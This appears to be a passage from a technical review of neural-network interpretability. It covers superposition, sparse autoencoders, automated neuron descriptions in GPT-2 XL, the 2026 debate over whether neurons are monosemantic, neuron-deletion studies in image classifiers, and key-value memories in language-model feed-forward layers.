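$$u_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad u_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad u_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The layer stores the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of this sum with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two.

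If only feature 1 is present, the three readings are (1, −0.5, −0.5). ReLU changes these to (1, 0, 0), which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the readings are (0.5, 0.5, −1), and ReLU changes these to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right features are active, but at half strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel and every reading is 0.

The scheme therefore works perfectly as long as features occur one at a time. To see when it is worthwhile, suppose that each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, and measure the squared error of the readings. The obvious alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a unit each and ignore feature 3. That costs 1 whenever feature 3 is present, or $p$ on average. Sharing the units costs 0.5 when exactly two features are present and 3 when all of them are:

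$$0.5 \cdot 3p^2(1-p) + 3p^3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$$

| Probability of each feature | Average error, third feature ignored | Average error, units shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0165 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00015 |

Sharing produces less error once the probability falls below about 0.46, and much less for rare features, because its error depends on two features appearing together. Most things a language model might need to recognise are rare in this sense. For example, a passage seldom contains both Hebrew and a DNA sequence.

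The ReLU is essential because without it, even a single active feature produces two false readings of −0.5, whose squared errors add up to 0.5. For rare features, the average error is then about $1.5p$, which is worse than ignoring the third feature.

Neither unit in this example represents just one feature. The first takes the value 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, and the second takes about 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3. Someone who recorded them would find two polysemantic units and no obvious sign that the layer represents three separate features. Larger layers can represent many more features per unit, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows far faster than the number of units.

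A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, though. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, two units represent two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, but both units respond to both features because the features don't line up with the units. The other two cases are features that the network represents nonlinearly, and inputs that it represents compositionally without separate features.

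### Looking for the features instead of the neurons

If features are directions that cut across neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations $a$ as a short list of active features:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d$$

The list $f$ is longer than $a$, often many times longer. Training reduces the difference between $a$ and the reconstruction $\hat{a}$, plus a penalty on the total of the entries in $f$. The penalty pushes most of those entries to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one dictionary feature.

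In the example with three features, an ideal SAE would have $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ as its directions. If the two units held (−0.5, 0.87), it would return (0, 1, 0), meaning that only feature 2 is present. Researchers don't know the directions in advance, so training has to find them from many recordings. Training relies on features being rare, which is also what makes superposition worthwhile, because features that always occurred together would be impossible to separate.

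Anthropic researchers applied the idea in 2023 to a small one-layer language model and broke down the activity of its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. A human rater who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in that study scored 0 on a scale that went up to 14, because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

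This result persuaded many researchers to study SAE features rather than neurons. But an SAE is a second network that only approximates the original. Researchers also choose how many features it has, so an SAE with 4,000 features doesn't mean that the original network distinguishes 4,000 things. SAE features don't have the same advantage for every purpose either, since Arora and colleagues found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis.

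### What the 1.7% counted

Another 2023 project gave neurons an even worse reputation. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, set out to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, without human help. Their method has three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4, a much stronger model, receives text excerpts on which the neuron fires strongly, together with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
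2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives only the description and some further text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. **Score.** The researchers compare the predicted activations with the real ones. A score near 1 means that the two rise and fall together, and a score near 0 means that the description is useless for prediction.

The often-quoted 1.7% refers to the 5,203 neurons whose descriptions scored above 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about half of the variation in a neuron's activations. The text used for this score included excerpts chosen because the neuron fires strongly on them. On randomly chosen text alone, only 732 neurons, or 0.2%, passed the threshold, which is why Cammarata calls the 1.7% the project's most generous measure.

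The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose descriptions pass the test, which can differ from the share that have a single meaning. A neuron with a single meaning can fail if its description is slightly too broad. Suppose four words in a ten-word passage are about sport, and the neuron fires on only one of them. If the description is "sport", GPT-4 predicts firing on all four, and the correlation is only 0.41, even though the neuron never fired on anything except sport. A neuron with two unrelated meanings can also pass if its description mentions both. For example, a neuron accurately described as "cat faces or fronts of cars" would have counted towards the 1.7%.

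The score therefore measures how well one model described a neuron and predicted its activations from the description. It depends on the neuron, but also on GPT-4, the excerpts it saw, and the short answer format. A low score means that this procedure failed, but a better one might succeed.

### One neuron with a different meaning in every dataset

High scores can mislead too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched several datasets for the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The top sentences from one dataset seemed to share a clear theme, while those from another seemed to share a different one.

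This happens partly because each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible sentences, so the sentences in it that activate a neuron most strongly tend to resemble one another, whatever else the neuron responds to. Someone who tested the cat-and-car neuron only on photographs of pets would find consistent evidence that it detects cats and wouldn't suspect a second meaning. Someone using only street scenes would conclude the same about cars.

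Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion for directions that combine several neurons, so switching from neurons to another set of directions doesn't remove it. They recommended testing any description on more than one dataset. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) nevertheless lists the finding among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons.

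### Cats, cars and the letter V

Cammarata's essay, which Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, begins by returning to the familiar grid of cat and car pictures and asking what single feature they might share. His answer is a V shape, since a cat's face narrows towards the chin and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point.

The V shape also explains responses that "cats and cars" would not predict. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron fires for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for foxes' faces but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases are stronger evidence than the original ones, because with a little imagination people can find a common theme in almost any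 two pictures. A theme that also fits trains and pool tables, and excludes some animals, is harder to dismiss as a coincidence. Cat legs, the third item in the 2020 description, fit the V shape less obviously.

Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The revision narrows the dispute to whether the pairing is arbitrary, since everyone now accepts that the neuron fires for both. Cammarata believes it is common for a neuron to detect different objects by a shared feature. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter thezvi, he counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

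He also withdraws the 2020 interpretation of the car detector that fed into dog neurons. Those neurons would store "car" only if a later neuron read the combination back out, as the dot products do in the three-feature example. Cammarata reports that nothing in InceptionV1 does this. Without such a neuron, the connections are only evidence that the dog neurons make some use of car-like shapes. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the required kind.

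Almost no neurons in the last layers of InceptionV1 were interpretable in the original studies. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture and to weak tools. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements designed to help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

### Branching or packing

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization. A neuron begins by detecting one pattern and extends to neighbouring ones as training continues, like a branch that puts out smaller branches. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then also detected "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, but watching it during training would show that "diy"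 links the two patterns.

Both explanations allow a neuron to respond to things that look unrelated, but superposition predicts that a network with fewer neurons will mix more unrelated things together, while recursive generalization predicts that it will form broader categories. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found broader categories in the smaller ones. For example, a small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds.

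This is probably his best evidence against superposition in image networks, because the result could have gone the other way. It applies less easily to language models. In the example with three features, sharing helps most when features are very rare, and text is full of names, phrases and facts that occur once in millions of words. Packing could be useless in an image classifier and still be useful in a language model that has to store facts about minor historical figures.

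For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on examples. One neuron in a frontier model fired mostly on "pr", but also on strings of encoded web addresses and some Bengali, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. But the addresses contained "pr" words once decoded, and so did the Bengali once translated. The example shows that a poor tool can make a simple neuron look complicated, but not how often that is the reason. His list of possible causes for apparent polysemanticity still includes superposition, along with bad tools, bad explanations, bad learning and recursive generalization.

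### Seventy and ninety per cent

Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools and estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer language model, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

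A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in a gated MLP can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Describing the two poles separately makes sense because their effects are opposite. But a neuron that uses both poles can have two jobs and still count as clean on each. If the poles were independent, a 90% rate per pole would mean both poles are clean in about 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would have one job for each sign.

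| Figure | What was counted | Condition for counting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | GPT-4's description predicts activations with a score above 0.7 |
| about 70% | 500 random neurons of GPT-2 XL | one main meaning |
| about 90% | neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | one main job, often with small related offshoots |

Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. As the table shows, they come from different models, units and conditions. Even within GPT-2 XL, the 1.7% is based on a test of prediction and the 70% on a judgement about meaning. The 70% comes from a random sample of 500, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, but the larger uncertainty is about what counts as one meaning.

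Cammarata acknowledges in a long note that the share depends on how one treats weak activations and on how closely related two things must be to count as one. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly for other voyages and steam engines. If only strong activations count, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples were relatively small. "Not an arbitrary mixture" is again an easier condition to meet than "one main job".

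La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of neurons in the scene classifier respond to unrelated things. Much of the gap between this result and the 90% above could come from weak activations, which they counted in full. Different networks and different judges may account for the rest.

### What a readable neuron would guarantee

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. If a shared history is enough to give the neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" a single meaning, then almost any neuron that developed gradually has one too. This neuron's history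 helps explain it, but an engineer who sees it fire still has to find out whether it has detected "iy" or "do it yourself".

His other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. Hindustan Times reports his worry that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they have the complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might do something dangerous in combination with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but the XOR network has the same structure. Even complete and correct descriptions of its two neurons would not mention "exactly one input is on".

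Cammarata's reply, in effect, is that the combinations become easier to work out as researchers describe more neurons, much as each solved word in a crossword limits the others. He calls the whole essay a working hypothesis, and he labels its last step, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative. The crossword comparison is plausible for ordinary behaviour, where many neurons can be checked against one another. It is less reassuring about rare behaviour, which might depend on the weak activations and small offshoots that fall outside the 90%.

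### Testing descriptions by what they predict

Goodfire followed the essay with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues examine which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later ones use its output, rather than whether its inputs share a meaning. They group firings with similar connections into one "mode". Most neurons have a single mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. Others have several, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

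They also tested whether weak activations matter. The model is a mixture of experts, so only some of its MLP neurons process any given token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in each run increased the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. So descriptions work worst for the activations that, on average, the model depends on least. But the loss over all text could rise this little even if performance on a few unusual tasks got much worse.

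For the strong activations, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers then tested by prediction:

- **Detection.** A second model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- **Simulation.** Activations predicted from the description, put in place of an ablated neuron's real ones, recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to recover.
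- **Synthesis.** Agents wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is less impressive than it sounds. If errors are equally common in both directions and a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 100, then among 10,000 passages, the description would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 with strong firing and wrongly pick out 495 others. Only about one in six of its selections would be right. The simulation result is more informative because it tests how well the description predicts the strength of firing at each token and measures the effect on the model. It is also the closest to a fair successor to the 2023 scores, although it covers only strong activations and uses a different scale.

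Cammarata is one of Tigges's colleagues on the study, and they work for the same company, so it is not an independent check of his essay. Shone and Dunlap, who worked at Anthropic, provide an independent check. They looked at what neurons add to the model's output and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs, it is as polysemantic as any cat-and-car neuron, but in both cases it raises the score of "John".

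The neuron's output vector is the same whatever makes it fire, but an automated description of when it fires did not mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure does not count cases where a neuron contributes different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. Individual neurons can therefore be readable even when the model's knowledge of a fact is spread across many of them.

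ROTATE, a method from 2026, splits a neuron's weight vector into components that each match their own set of words in the vocabulary, using only the weights. Removing one component weakens the matching response and leaves the others largely intact. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a neuron is always the smallest meaningful unit. It also suggests that the mixture inside a neuron is simple enough to separate without training an SAE on the whole layer.

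The most direct comparison using human judgement favours dictionary features. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared single neurons in image networks with features from dictionary learning, which includes SAEs. The version first posted in 2024 describes three experiments in which 560 participants found the dictionary features easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers. These features also contributed more to the network's decisions. Cammarata's account is consistent with part of this result, since he also found the deep layers of older image networks hard to read and blamed their architecture. His V shape suggests another reason, because researchers had looked at the same pictures of a cat and a car for years without thinking of a V, and participants who see them for a few seconds probably will not think of it either.

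## Deleting neurons and groups of neurons in image classifiers

A neuron can have one clear meaning and still contribute little to the network's performance. If researchers delete a neuron that fires only for cats and the network still recognises cats, that neuron is at most one of several ways the network recognises them. Between 2018 and 2020, several teams deleted neurons from image classifiers to test whether selective neurons matter more than others, and their results at first seemed to conflict.

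### Cat neurons and confusing neurons

The dispute began at the AI company DeepMind with Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They gave each neuron a class selectivity score:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{max}}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The score is 0 if the neuron responds equally to all classes and 1 if it is active for only one.

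When there are many classes, a neuron can score high without favoring a single class. One that fires equally for 10 of 1,000 classes and never for the others scores 0.98. The score can also be too low, since a neuron that carries a little information about every class scores near zero. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the class, and got similar results.

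They studied a small MLP that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In each network, they set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

Selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where deleting the more selective filters tended to do less harm. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a post for general readers, Morcos and Barrett (2018) concluded that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing neurons with no obvious preference.

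The XOR network shows how this can happen. If we treat its two answers as classes, $h_1$ has an average activation of 1 on both, so its selectivity is 0. The neuron $h_2$ averages 0.5 on one class and 0 on the other, so its selectivity is 1. Yet deleting the unselective neuron $h_1$ makes the network get two of the four answers wrong, while deleting $h_2$ makes it get only one wrong.

For the same reason, comparing neurons across layers can be misleading. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes a network whose first layer extracts general features and whose second layer combines them into class-specific ones. If researchers delete the least selective neurons of the whole network, they mostly delete the first layer, and the second layer loses the features it combines. The damage is large, but researchers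 can't infer from it whether selective neurons matter more than unselective ones in the same layer.

### Networks that memorise their labels

Morcos and colleagues also deleted groups of neurons to compare networks that had learned general patterns with networks that had memorised their training data. To force memorisation, they shuffled some or all of the training labels, so a picture of a ship might be labelled "frog". No general pattern predicts such labels. They then deleted more and more neurons, in ten different random orders, and tracked accuracy on the training images.

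Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after far fewer deletions than networks trained on the true labels. Morcos and colleagues had expected this, because a network that memorizes each answer separately has to use more of its capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something it uses.

The pattern also held without shuffled labels. Of 200 networks with the same design and CIFAR-10 training data, the five that did best on new images tolerated deletion better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks, trained with 96 different settings, tolerance of deletion had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. Deleting neurons could therefore help engineers choose between networks without a separate test set, at least on simple datasets like CIFAR-10.

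A network can also tolerate deletions because it holds several copies of the same information. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random fraction of the neurons at each step. Networks trained with dropout to memorise shuffled labels for images of digits withstood deletions up to about the fraction dropped in training, beyond which their accuracy fell steeply. Morcos and colleagues suggest that such a network makes just enough copies of its information to withstand the dropout used in training.

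### The bed neuron

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They deleted single neurons from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured accuracy on each class separately. In an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene, one neuron in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

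The two results are consistent because every class had the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers that average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points, and the bedroom loss lowers it by another 0.04. Some classes also improve slightly without the neuron, which offsets part of the losses. Measured by overall accuracy, a neuron that matters to only a few classes therefore looks nearly useless, and one that helps every class by half a point looks more important than the bed neuron.

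Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding for overall accuracy, which fell less when they deleted more selective neurons. But accuracy on the worst-affected class fell more. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, deletion lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

Picking out the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will always do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues ran a control experiment that addresses much of this problem. They rotated the layer's activations onto random axes, deleted one axis at a time, and rotated back. The worst-hit class lost less than when they deleted real neurons, even though they selected it the same way. They could also predict the worst-hit class from the concepts a neuron matched, and were right for about 39% of neurons in networks not used to fit the predictor. Random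 guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time, though favouring the classes damaged most often would do better.

### Twenty neurons for a ski resort

Bau and colleagues (2020) extended the class-by-class approach to small groups of neurons. They used VGG-16, another network trained on the 365 scene classes, and ranked the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a chosen class. They ranked the neurons using training images and measured the drop in accuracy on held-out images, so that quirks of the test images could not inflate the measured drop.

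The four most important neurons for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The test scores how accurately the network tells ski resorts from all other scenes. Ski resorts and other scenes have equal total weight, so a network that never answers "ski resort" gets 50%.

| Neurons deleted | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
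| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| all except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If false alarms are rare, the first three scores mean that the network recognises about 63%, 28% and 7% of ski resorts. The drop from 63% to 7% alone would lower overall accuracy by only 0.15 points. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so other classes must have lost accuracy too, presumably including scenes with snow or mountains.

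The last row shows that 20 neurons are nearly enough for this one distinction. The test is lenient, though, because it gives ski resorts and all other scenes equal weight. Mislabeling 5% of the other scenes as ski resorts lowers the score by only 2.5 points, but in a validation set with 100 images per class it would produce 1,820 false positives, compared with 100 actual ski resort images.

The result was similar for the other classes. Deleting the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while deleting the other 492 reduced it by an average of 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues also found supporting evidence in an undamaged network. They altered a picture of a ski resort so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, but the network classified it as a bedroom. Theneurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees had become less active, and those for beds,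 heads and sofas more active. Across more than 1,000 altered images, the neurons whose activity changed most were those that the deletion experiments had shown to be important for the two classes involved.

These experiments also show the difference between selectivity for a concept and selectivity for a class. A snow neuron detects one concept but helps identify several scene classes, so its class selectivity may be modest. In VGG-16, neurons that were important to many classes matched concepts better than neurons that were important to only one class or none. Morcos and colleagues had measured selectivity for classes and said that their result might not extend to features such as snow. Their finding about "cat neurons" is therefore weak evidence about most of the neurons that Network Dissection labels.

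### Training a network without selective neurons

Deletion removes a neuron from a network that learned to rely on it, so it can't show whether the network had to learn selective neurons at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \cdot \text{average selectivity}$$

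A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. On CIFAR-10, the selectivity of a 20-layer network could be reduced by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and almost eliminated with a loss of about 2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, penalising selectivity improved the accuracy of an 18-layer network by more than 2 points. Rewarding it made every network worse. The researchers also searched for selective mixtures of neurons and found less selectivity there as well, so the networks had not simply moved their selectivity into mixtures.

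So class-selective neurons are one way to classify images, and some networks manage without them. This doesn't contradict the ski-resort result, because a network that has learned to rely on such neurons can still perform worse when they are deleted.

It is less clear why ordinary training produces class-selective neurons. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a ResNet-50 through its training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (the first pass through the training data). In the early and middle parts of the network, it fell within a few more epochs, and deleting the most selective neurons there did more damage early in training than later. In the last part of the network, selectivity stayed high, and throughout training, deleting selective neurons did more harm than deleting random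 ones.

When Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity from the start of training, the network ended up significantly worse, but when they waited until epoch 5, the penalty made little difference. They suspect that selective neurons in early layers are left over from a crude shortcut that helps a network start learning. The harm from an early penalty is hard to reconcile with the improvement on Tiny ImageNet, where the penalty also applied during the early epochs. The networks and datasets differ in size, and nobody has shown which difference matters.

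### Neurons that fire together and neurons whose loss hurts alike

The 20 neurons that matter most for a class may be otherwise unrelated. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea of functional neuron populations from neuroscience. They looked for populations of neurons that fire together and populations of neurons whose deletion affects accuracy in a similar way.

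They trained the same small network separately on handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. The network has three convolutional layers of 64 filters each and two further layers of 512 neurons each. For each network, they recorded every neuron's activity on 9,984 test images, counting each position in a filter's output as a separate neuron. They then used a program called UMAP to place the 17,280 neurons on a two-dimensional plot, so that neurons with similar activity across the images lie close together.

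The researchers coloured this map in three ways: by how strongly each neuron fired for an example of a class, by its class selectivity, and by which class lost the most accuracy when they deleted it. Each class had distinct clusters, but the clusters for selectivity differed from those for strong firing, and the pattern of damage matched neither. In the clothing network, the number of neurons whose deletion most hurt accuracy on trousers was almost three times the number for the next class in the dataset, and deleting a few neurons improved accuracy on that next class.

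Meyes and colleagues conclude that firing strength, selectivity and damage are each insufficient alone to tell how important a neuron is. This is plausible and agrees with the XOR example, but the evidence is loose. They compared the coloured maps by eye. The colours for firing strength come from a single image of each class, while those for damage come from all of its test images, so we should expect some mismatch. They also point out that deleting one neuron can't distinguish a neuron that is important by itself from one that belongs to an important path.

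Larger deletions hurt some classes much more than others. After the researchers deleted a random half of the first layer's filters in the network for Japanese characters, one character lost 30.9 points and another lost only 0.4. The first character may need more neurons, or the second may have more backup neurons. Deleting random halves doesn't show which explanation is right.

### NeurFlow

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) find the paths between groups by working backwards from the output neuron for a class, such as "bee". They cut pictures of that class into patches of several sizes and find the 50 that make a target neuron fire most strongly. Then they look in the previous layer for the neurons whose deletion would change this set of 50 the most, which they call core concept neurons.

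There are about 10³⁰ ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 512, too many to try. Cao and colleagues instead score each earlier neuron with Integrated Gradients and keep the 16 with the largest absolute scores. They then repeat the procedure layer by layer, using the neurons they kept as the next targets.

A neuron's 50 patches may show several things, so a clustering algorithm sorts them into sets of similar patches. Neurons with similar sets form a group. A polysemantic neuron can belong to more than one group. For example, a neuron that responds to both petals and leaves can belong to a petal group and a leaf group.

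The weights of the links between neurons are the same scores, each divided by the sum of their absolute values. If three core neurons have scores of 6, 3 and −1 for one set of a target's patches, their links have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. The link between two groups is the sum of the links between their members. GPT-4o, a language model that can process images, then labels the groups.

Cao and colleagues tested the choice of core neurons on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. Deleting core neurons nearly always changed a target's patches more than deleting the same number of random neurons. Deleting the core neurons for a class in one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy on that class almost to zero, while deleting random neurons had little effect. When they kept only the 16 core neurons in a layer, the network preserved much more of its accuracy than when they kept 16 random ones.

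Random neurons are a weak baseline, because most neurons in a layer have little effect on any given target. A simpler method than NeurFlow, which picks the earlier neurons with the largest connecting weights, came much closer to NeurFlow's results. On average, deleting the neurons NeurFlow chose displaced about four more of the 50 patches than the simpler method did in ResNet-50, and less than one more in GoogLeNet.

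NeurFlow's groups of neurons can help explain why ResNet-50 wrongly classifies some pictures as bees. Other researchers had noticed that captions of pictures classified as bees often mentioned flower petals, which suggested but did not prove that petals influence the network. NeurFlow found separate groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. In pictures wrongly classified as bees, the petal and background groups were usually active. Deleting either group changed the prediction to another class, while deleting random neurons barely affected it.

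This is good evidence that the neurons in the petal group cause the mistake, but weaker evidence that they work as a group. Testing that would require comparing the damage from deleting them together with the damage from deleting each alone, as the interaction formula does for pairs. For single neurons, the paper's scores agreed well with the effect of deletion, with correlations above 0.6 in every layer tested. The agreement weakened as the deleted sets grew, which suggests that the neurons' effects don't simply add up. Cao and colleagues also note that the method uses only a neuron's strongest activations, and they have tried it only on convolutional networks.

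### Backups and unnatural states

Deleting neurons in pairs can still miss redundant neurons. Suppose three neurons detect snow and the network needs only one of them. Deleting any one or two does no damage, so the interaction of every pair is zero and all three neurons look irrelevant. Only deleting all three reveals their role. Deleting random groups will seldom reveal it, because 20 neurons picked at random from 512 include a particular three only about once in 20,000 tries. With six neurons, researchers can delete every possible subset, as one study of a language model did, but 20 neurons have more than a million subsets.

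Deleting more neurons at once is more likely to remove every backup, but it creates activations that no picture would produce. The rest of the network may then fail because its input is strange, even if it could work without the deleted neurons. The replacement value also matters. When Morcos and colleagues held growing numbers of CIFAR-10 filters at their average activation, accuracy fell more than when they set the filters to zero. A likely reason is that a selective filter is inactive on most pictures, so holding it at its average adds a small false signal on those pictures.

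A network that still works after a large deletion is therefore more informative than one that fails. VGG-16 could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 492 of 512 neurons removed, so the remaining 20 must provide most of the information it needs for that task. Its drop to 2.1% accuracy over all classes is harder to interpret, because the missing neurons and the network's unnatural state both contribute. When a small deletion does harm, researchers can check whether the unnatural state is responsible by deleting the same number of random neurons. Zhou and colleagues did this for each scene class and found that removing the five most important neurons lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, while removing five random ones had almost no effect.

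## Word, position and confidence neurons in GPT-2 and similar models

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so researchers can delete neurons and see which classes it recognizes less accurately. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position in a text, and researchers don't know in advance which ones to test. In most of the studies below, they therefore first recorded neurons' activations over millions of tokens, then checked which tokens' scores the neurons' output vectors raise or lower.

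### Text patterns in, next words out

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, picking ten random neurons from the 4,096 in each layer. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings on which it fired most strongly. Graduate students then looked for repeated patterns in these and found at least one for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns mostly concerned wording. One neuron in the first layer fired on text ending in "substitutes". Topics became more common from layer 10 upwards, where one neuron in layer 16 fired on text about television shows.

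Geva and colleagues describe the feed-forward layer as a key-value memory. A neuron's input vector is the key, which matches a pattern in the text, and its output vector is the value, which raises the scores of tokens likely to come next. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents this as one interpretation of the layer.

The evidence for the keys rests on a lenient standard. A pattern counted if it occurred in at least three of the 25 examples, only one student looked at each neuron, and the students found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average. They also saw only the examples that activated each neuron most strongly.

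To test the values, the researchers compared the token that each output vector raises most with the token that followed in the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in later layers. A random pick from the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would match 0.0004% of the time, but that is a very low baseline, since always guessing "the" would be right for roughly one English word in twenty. Some matches are specific, though. One neuron in layer 15 raises "each" most, and "each" came next in 68% of its 50 strongest examples, including a sentence about bees and wasps that resemble each other.

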